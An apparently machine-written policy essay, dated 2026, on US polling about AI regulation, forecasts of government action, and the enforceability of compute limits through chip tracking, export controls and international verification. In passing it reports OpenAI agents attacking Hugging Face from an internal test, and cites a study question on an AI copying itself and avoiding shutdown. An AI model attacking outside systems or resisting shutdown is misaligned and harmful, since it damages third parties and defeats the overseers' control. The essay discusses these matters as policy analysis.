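Politicians who want to restrict AI need voters to support them, or at least not to punish them for it. In an AP-NORC Center poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the speed was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

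AP-NORC ran this poll in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. If people become more worried as AI becomes more dangerous, earlier polls should show less concern.

### What the incidents changed

Several pollsters had asked similar questions before July, including Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), YouGov (2026) and Fox News (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*), which asked registered voters about the use of AI.

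| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Fox News | Early 2026 | About 60% | About 30% | 6% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 71% | Not given | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The incidents seem to have changed opinion on this question very little. The comparison is rough, because the polls worded the question differently and 16% of the people in Pew's poll said they weren't sure. Without them, Pew's figure would be 75%. Almost nobody in AP-NORC's poll was undecided, since its three answers add up to 99%, so concern could even have fallen.

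Asking the same question twice is a better test. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large, a difference of less than four points could easily be due to chance. The comparison also can't measure the first reaction to the attack, because Hugging Face had disclosed it before August.

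The incidents may have had little effect because most people already wanted restrictions. In May, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that nearly eight in ten registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Three years before the attack, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of 1,001 Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up.

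Defenders of the late-response claim expect voters to support politicians who fear AI. Voters already did by 2023, but Congress passed no AI safety law in the next three years. This weakens the claim, because something besides public support must have been missing.

Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on AI since the spring. In YouGov's poll of late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans held that view. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who in September rejected calls for a slowdown, but the polls' different methods may also explain the wider gap. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) described AI as an issue that had not strongly polarised voters in advanced democracies. If US voters are now polarising, a strict law will be harder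 to pass, because it needs Republican votes in the Senate.

Voters agree more about some dangers of AI than others. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities in both parties. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). People seem most convinced of the danger they had just read about. A law against AI hacking should therefore be easier to pass than a limit on superintelligence, roughly as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict.

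### How much voters care

A voter can support strict AI rules without caring whether a candidate supports them. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

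Some of the 27% may have answered without much thought. Others may believe their answer and see no way to prevent the outcome. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who brought up the film *Terminator*, told AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that expert warnings about extinction have not clearly increased public interest in regulation, despite the news coverage.

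Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News exit poll from the November elections in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. This doesn't show a ninefold rise in concern since Jain's poll, because voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor, while Jain's poll allowed only two. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

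People may vote against data centres for reasons other than AI safety. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports the views of 1,000 adults in August. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its developers.

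A politician could satisfy most of these voters by making companies build elsewhere and pay for their own power, but that wouldn't make AI models any safer. Local bans could still slow AI development, whatever the voters' reasons, if they left companies with too few places to build.

Opinion polls are better evidence that strict rules would be popular than that politicians will pass them. They suggest that a member of Congress who votes for safety standards has little to fear from most voters, but they can't show whether that member would defy a president, party leader or donor to do it.

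### Whether support survives the costs

Polls on AI safety are more useful when they make people choose between safety and another goal, because almost everyone favors safety when it requires no tradeoff. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found a similar split, with eight in ten voters choosing careful development and two in ten choosing rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

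People answering these questions could still hope that a careful America would stay ahead anyway. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told it might give China the lead.

Support for a complete ban is weaker. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices in June:

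- 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.
- 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI.
- 63% preferred a ban to no regulation.

The institute favours a cautious approach to AI, and the wording of a poll question can influence the answers. But the first result fits what less committed pollsters found. The third result suggests that politicians who block moderate rules could make a ban more popular, as long as voters think the only options are a ban or going without such rules.

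Public opinion is less consistent on the race with China. In a 16–18 September poll of 2,051 adults, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too or the American lead is large enough to survive a delay. Opponents of regulation can appeal to the wish to outpace China without disputing the wish to slow down.

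Polls also differ on how much Americans value leading the world in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called U.S. leadership extremely or very important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a higher figure, and found that people who knew AI applications better attached more importance to leadership. That is a reason to doubt that support for restraint will automatically grow as AI spreads, though it doesn't prove that using AI changes anyone's mind.

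Short arguments about China don't seem to change people's views much. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment in which researchers showed Americans different messages about an AI arms race. Most did little to change their preferences, though one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

### What happens when people read about AI doing harm

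Researchers can isolate the effect of an incident on public opinion by telling some people about a harmful use of AI and comparing their answers with those of a group that wasn't told. National polls can't isolate it, because people hear about an incident along with everything else in the news.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) examined how people respond to reports of campaigns using AI to deceive voters. People who read about the deception were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use, favour strict oversight of AI in elections, and put safety ahead of innovation.

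This result supports the optimists, who expect alarming events to increase the demand for strict rules. But the participants answered soon after reading, whereas real incidents quickly attract counterarguments. In September 2026, 69% of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, and they had probably also heard Trump's reply. News of harm may have a real effect that fades or meets resistance, which would be consistent with both the experiment and the flat national polls.

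Party differences may not be permanent. In the experiment, among people who had not read about the deception, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban on AI, but two years later Democrats were the more worried party.

### Whether voters expect good rules

Many people who want regulation doubt that they will get it. In the Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Most wanted slow and heavily regulated development, but about half expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards.

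Americans also disagree about who should write the rules. In December 2025, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to compare pairs of regulatory proposals for AI in workplaces, policing and war. They tended to prefer government rules to industry rules, and international rules to national ones.

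About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. This gives either party a chance to win those voters with strict rules. It also means neither party has much of a reputation on the issue to lose yet.

### Forecasts of what governments would do

In 2023 the forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 forecasters and AI experts. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports a median forecast of a 10% chance that the United States would restrict the compute used to train AI by 2025, or 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. On average, five or six people answered each question.

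"Catastrophe" is misleading here because it covered any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a head of state or senior minister from one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to express concern in public, even if nobody died. The participants gave an 80% chance of such an event by 2030, but only a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then.

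The workshop's participants predicted that a fairly mild warning shot would triple the chance of strict action but still leave it unlikely. A much worse disaster might have a much larger effect, but these forecasts don't cover one.

Several of the workshop's forecasts have now resolved. One way to score them is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the results. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

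| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on training compute by 2025 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, under Biden's order | 0.72 |
| US president opposes AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% | No | 0.01 |
| Chinese president opposes AI racing by 2025 | 5% | No | 0.00 |
| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No | 0.16 |
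| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |

The average is 0.20, only slightly better than forecasting 50% every time. Some of these outcomes involve judgement, and one strongly affects the average. Biden's executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the question required the rule to be in force in 2026, the answer is no and the average improves to 0.08.

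The forecasters' largest error was giving a 15% chance to a measure that Biden ordered within six months, without any disaster to prompt it. That supports the optimists' view. Their next largest error supports the opposite view, because powerful open-source models, which are the hardest to restrain, arrived sooner than they expected. Six forecasts are too few to show whether the group was generally too pessimistic about governments.

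Another forecast shows how hard restraint is to define. The workshop gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI laboratories would jointly commit to limiting development or deployment before 2027. The companies' Seoul promise arguably meets that description. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the promise and still badly overestimated how much it would slow anyone down.

The researcher Matthew Barnett, who made the optimists' case in 2023, put the chance of sensible US rules on AI deception before 2035 at 60–90%. His estimate is compatible with the workshop's pessimism, because rules on deception are a smaller step than restrictions on compute and his forecast covers a much longer period. Even if he is right, the rules could arrive too late, since none of the three forecasters in the Asterisk essay had a median date later than 2035 for AI that matches the best humans.

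### Why experts and forecasters disagree

People who have studied AI risk carefully still disagree widely about it, partly because they disagree about how well society will respond. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records on a wide range of questions.

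*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports how the two groups' forecasts changed over eight weeks of reading and debate. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

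The four main disagreements about the long term were how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. A sceptic's estimate of 0.12% therefore does not show confidence in governments, because someone could reach it while expecting regulation to fail completely.

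Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. They took this early concern as a sign that a stronger response would follow. The group's median estimate still ended at 20%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that events before 2030 could answer and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

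The researchers expected the answer to this question to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, they describe a sceptic who starts with a 1% estimate. If an event with a 20% chance of happening did happen, the sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4%. Otherwise it would fall to about 0.4%. A warning can therefore more than triple a sceptic's estimate and still leave it far below the worried group's.

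People can agree on a law without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". At the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12%, however, regulation would be worthwhile only if failing to regulate a real danger were at least about 830 times as bad as imposing an unnecessary rule.

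The study is weaker evidence of how legislators will behave. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, and found many of the worried ones through the funder's staff and the effective altruism movement, whose members often work on AI risk. None of the 22 had to win an election or strike a deal. Members of Congress can pass a law while disagreeing about why it is needed, or block one they privately think is justified. Eight weeks of careful argument barely changed either group's views, so Congress is more likely to act because of bargaining and pressure from voters than because one side persuades the other about the odds of extinction.

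## Whether rules could bind those who would evade them

Suppose Congress and a few other governments pass strict laws on frontier AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Google would probably obey most of the rules, because courts can reach their offices and bank accounts. But the laws would also have to restrain companies that move abroad, rival states, and people who download open-weight models or steal closed ones.

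Regulators have one big advantage because, although a model is only a file, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and just three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore track each new chip to the data centre that installs it.

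Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide once they are running. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts of electricity. The building is small, so the cooling towers it needs look out of place.

### A licensed company at home

A government can observe a domestic company more closely than it can observe anyone else. It can require the company to report large training runs, as the EU already does above 10^25 operations, and compare the reports with chip purchases and electricity bills. Inspectors can count the chips and rerun part of a declared training job to check the result. If the company refuses to cooperate, the government can have the company's electricity cut off.

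A dishonest company might claim that its chips were only answering customers' questions when they were training a new model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can expose this deception. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in step, which leaves a pattern in the electricity they use. In a long training run, the test catches most cheating within a day. The method is still a research result, and a company that knew about the test might find a less regular way to train.

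A power meter reveals much less about what finished models do, such as the attack that OpenAI agents made on Hugging Face from an internal test. A regulator that can only remove products from the market cannot restrict a model that a company never sells. The company might also use the model to speed up its AI research, so the most dangerous period could begin before outsiders know the model exists.

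To detect dangerous use inside a company, a regulator would need records of what the agents did, evaluators on the premises, and employees who could report problems without losing their jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators, which is a start, but they did so voluntarily.

### A company that moves abroad

A developer could register in another country within weeks, but moving its data centres would be harder. It would have to ship its chips, buy new ones or rent them. If the United States and its allies controlled all three routes, the company would gain little by leaving. It would probably also want to sell to Americans and Europeans, which would give their governments more leverage over it.

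To control exported chips, governments need to know where the chips end up. One method is to send a chip a signal and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives two thousandths of a second after the signal is sent, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

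Nvidia sells software that does something similar. The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, and the company said that its chips had no hardware tracking or kill switches. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install the software. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date, and that a Georgetown University research centre estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, the distinction that matters most for export controls.

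The software covers roughly 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts its coverage at more than 100,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million. The TechRadar article also says that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia says that its cryptographic check of a chip's identity works on its two newest generations but not on the one that includes the H100.

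Finding a chip in the wrong country doesn't stop anyone from using it. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks or something similar for exported AI chips. But according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, it doesn't require a kill switch. Nvidia could refuse to sell the owner more chips, but the ones already there would keep working.

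### What happened when the United States restricted chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the best available test of whether governments can control AI hardware, although they were meant to hold back a rival rather than make AI safer.

The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

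These estimates are uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records, but customs figures support them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

A rough calculation shows why even partial smuggling matters. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, then 660,000 of them in one place could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in under five days. Smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, so nobody could do this in practice, but 5% of them working together could do it in about three months.

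The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows how slow enforcement can be. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), American authorities began investigating the company in 2024 over possible export violations. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, along with six other companies, until 23 November 2026. By then Megaspeed had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

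The blacklisting came during a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that China rejects the espionage allegations, and that Alibaba, which owns one of the blacklisted companies, denies diverting any chips. On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

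Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, but they could also get computing power without smuggling by renting those chips in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a rule of October 2023 stopped exports to third countries "for" Chinese companies but didn't clearly cover renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

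The Commerce Department closed most of this loophole three years later, on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. This limit is strict because, on the assumption above, a cluster of that size would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit can also apply to chips already installed and to linked data centres that share work.

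The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. In its model, blocking each 10% of the rented computing power delays China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would delay it by more than five months.

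But the rule exempts systems that only recommend content, such as videos, and a company could claim the exemption for chips it uses for something else. When it came out, the rule also didn't cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, and had asked Congress for new authority.

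Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The first is the Chip Security Act. The second would ban sales of the newest chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of them. The third would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. As of 4 December, Congress had neither released the final text nor passed it. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but the White House could still lobby for changes, and a year earlier it helped Nvidia get a similar measure removed.

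The government has also been willing to relax its own controls. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping its most powerful permitted chip to China. If they had all arrived, their number would have been comparable to that of all the chips smuggled into China in the previous years.

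Even so, the controls have held China back. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. ChinaTalk cites an analysis suggesting that six leading Chinese models show signs of having been developed with restricted Nvidia chips. Their developers would probably not have rented or smuggled these chips if Chinese ones had been as good. The record suggests that governments can make a rival's frontier training slower and more expensive, but not that they can prevent it.

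### A rival state's hidden data centres

Unlike a company, a government that wants to evade an agreement can keep inspectors out, falsify electricity records and threaten whistleblowers. Other countries would then have to find its data centres from outside its borders.

Satellites can detect large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an experimental program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Power records are also less useful for finding small sites, because there are at most about 1,300 known data centres above 10 megawatts but at least 10,000 above a tenth of a megawatt.

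Deliberate concealment makes the rules harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also estimate that outsiders can't identify the owners of roughly a million existing chips. Any single hidden site probably contains far fewer, but tracking only new chips still wouldn't be enough.

Some places where a state might hide AI training would be hard to use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train on 100,000 H100s under the sea only if demanding conditions were met, mainly because large training runs need constant manual repairs. Investigators could also watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

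Combining several detection methods works better than relying on one. If satellites, power records and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a site, it would escape all three only 12.5% of the time. But a state that put a small data centre under an existing military base might evade satellites and power records at once, leaving informants as the main way to find it.

### How a fixed limit gets weaker

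Hidden sites become more useful as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Estimates of how fast this happens range widely. Suppose the computing power needed for a particular dangerous ability falls threefold each year, and that it takes 10^26 operations today. After *t* years, the limit needed to catch the same ability is

10^26 / 3^*t*.

After two years, that is about 1.1 × 10^25. The table also shows how many H100s could complete the training in 100 days at the same speed per chip as before.

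| Years from now | Limit needed (operations) | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |

Within about a year, the training would fit in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably. If the requirement fell tenfold each year instead, the limit would have to drop to 10^24 after two years, and about 290 H100s would be enough for the training. A developer could use fewer by training for longer.

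Legislators could write a falling computing threshold into the law, but each cut would cover more companies, universities and harmless models. The supply of chips is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing power needed to produce a dangerous ability also falls threefold each year, the share of new chips that an evader has to obtain falls 7.5-fold a year.

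This is a strong reason to set up enforcement early. If inspectors track chips from the factory, they will still know where those chips are however small the limit becomes, but any chips that disappeared before tracking began get more dangerous every year.

### A verified agreement between the United States and China

Early tracking on this scale would need both leading AI powers to cooperate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, describes how this might work. Governments would gather AI chips into declared data centres and accept continuous checks there. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm they stayed off.

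The draft bans training above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their bans at 10^27, a thousand times higher. The lower limit allows for several years of efficiency gains. If the number of operations required fell threefold each year, it would take just over four years to drop from 10^26 to 10^24. But the lower limit would also forbid new models much smaller than today's best, so it would be far harder to persuade voters and companies to accept it.

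Much of the equipment for such an agreement already exists. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. More advanced methods, such as chips that securely report their own activity, would make inspections less intrusive but need more development.

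The political obstacles are greater. China would have to declare its chips, including any smuggled ones, and trust a supply chain that American allies control. The United States would have to admit inspectors to data centres that hold its companies' secrets. Each would worry that the other had hidden some chips, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. The two governments' talks in 2026 hadn't even settled what counts as an AI incident.

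China wants advanced chips and the United States wants to know what China does with them, so Washington could offer chips for use in data centres that inspectors monitor. This bargain will become less attractive to China as its own chips improve. Huang argues that the export controls are speeding up that improvement by giving Huawei a protected home market. If he is right, the United States would get better terms from an early agreement than from one it sought after a disaster.

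Both governments would also need to agree on what happens when inspectors find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address this, although a state may accept being caught if the only consequence is criticism. Cutting off chip supplies would be a serious penalty for a country that still depended on imports.

An agreement limited to the largest training runs therefore looks technically feasible now. It could probably stop either country from openly racing ahead, and it would give both some warning of a secret attempt. But it couldn't guarantee that nobody was training a smaller model in secret.

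### People who already have the model

Limits on training do nothing about a model that has already been published. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model acquired a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model might therefore have it by May. The lag is an average for general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could take more or less time to spread.

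Governments can forbid companies on their territory from publishing a dangerous model, and can order websites to remove it. They can't find every private copy, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards for a small fraction of what the model cost to train. Restraint by most developers wouldn't help much, because a single developer could still release a dangerous model, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

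Control over chips still limits some kinds of misuse. Somebody with a single computer couldn't run hundreds of copies of a large model for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and a cloud company that checks its customers could notice an attempt to rent enough chips. But a terrorist who wanted advice on making a virus would need only one copy, which could run on a few chips in a private building. To guard against that, governments have to prevent the model's release or make its advice harder to use, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA.

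A thief who steals a closed model's weights poses a similar problem, except that the public may never learn that the copy exists. The best chance to stop the theft is while it is happening. At a gigabit per second, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing data from the computers that hold the weights to a megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, giving security staff much longer to notice.

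Governments could require such precautions, and they cost far less than stopping development. They would work best against criminals and careless insiders. A rival state might bribe several employees or steal the hardware, and it would already have chips to run the model. As ChinaTalk points out, even stolen models take a lot of computing power to run at scale, so export controls would limit what a state could do with them but would not make the theft harmless.

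### Whether others would do it anyway

Opponents of strict rules often say that if one country or company stops, others will build the same AI anyway. The evidence partly supports them. Smugglers got round the export controls, open-weight developers stay close behind the leaders, and no inspector can find every small data centre.

But the others are fast partly because they learn from the leaders which methods work and can train their own models on answers from the leaders' models, a technique called distillation. If the leaders slowed down, the others would have less to copy. A four-month lag in matching existing models doesn't show how quickly followers could build a model that nobody had built before.

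Suppose, for example, that the leaders stop for a year while a follower four months behind carries on at full speed and draws level after four months. If it keeps up that speed, it ends the year eight months ahead of where the leaders stopped. If it slows to half speed because it has nobody left to copy, it ends the year four months ahead. Without the halt, the leaders would have been twelve months ahead of that point, so the halt delays the most advanced AI in the world by four months in the first case and eight in the second.

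Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Chinese developers have made discoveries of their own, so they would still make some progress. But they have far fewer chips, and would find it harder to run the leaders' expensive experiments themselves than to copy the results.

In both cases someone eventually builds the more advanced system, so a halt is most useful if people use the time to make AI safer or to bring the followers into an agreement. The leaders also lose their lead, so an American government that ordered its own companies to stop would have good reason to tighten its chip controls at the same time and to offer to relax them if China stopped too.
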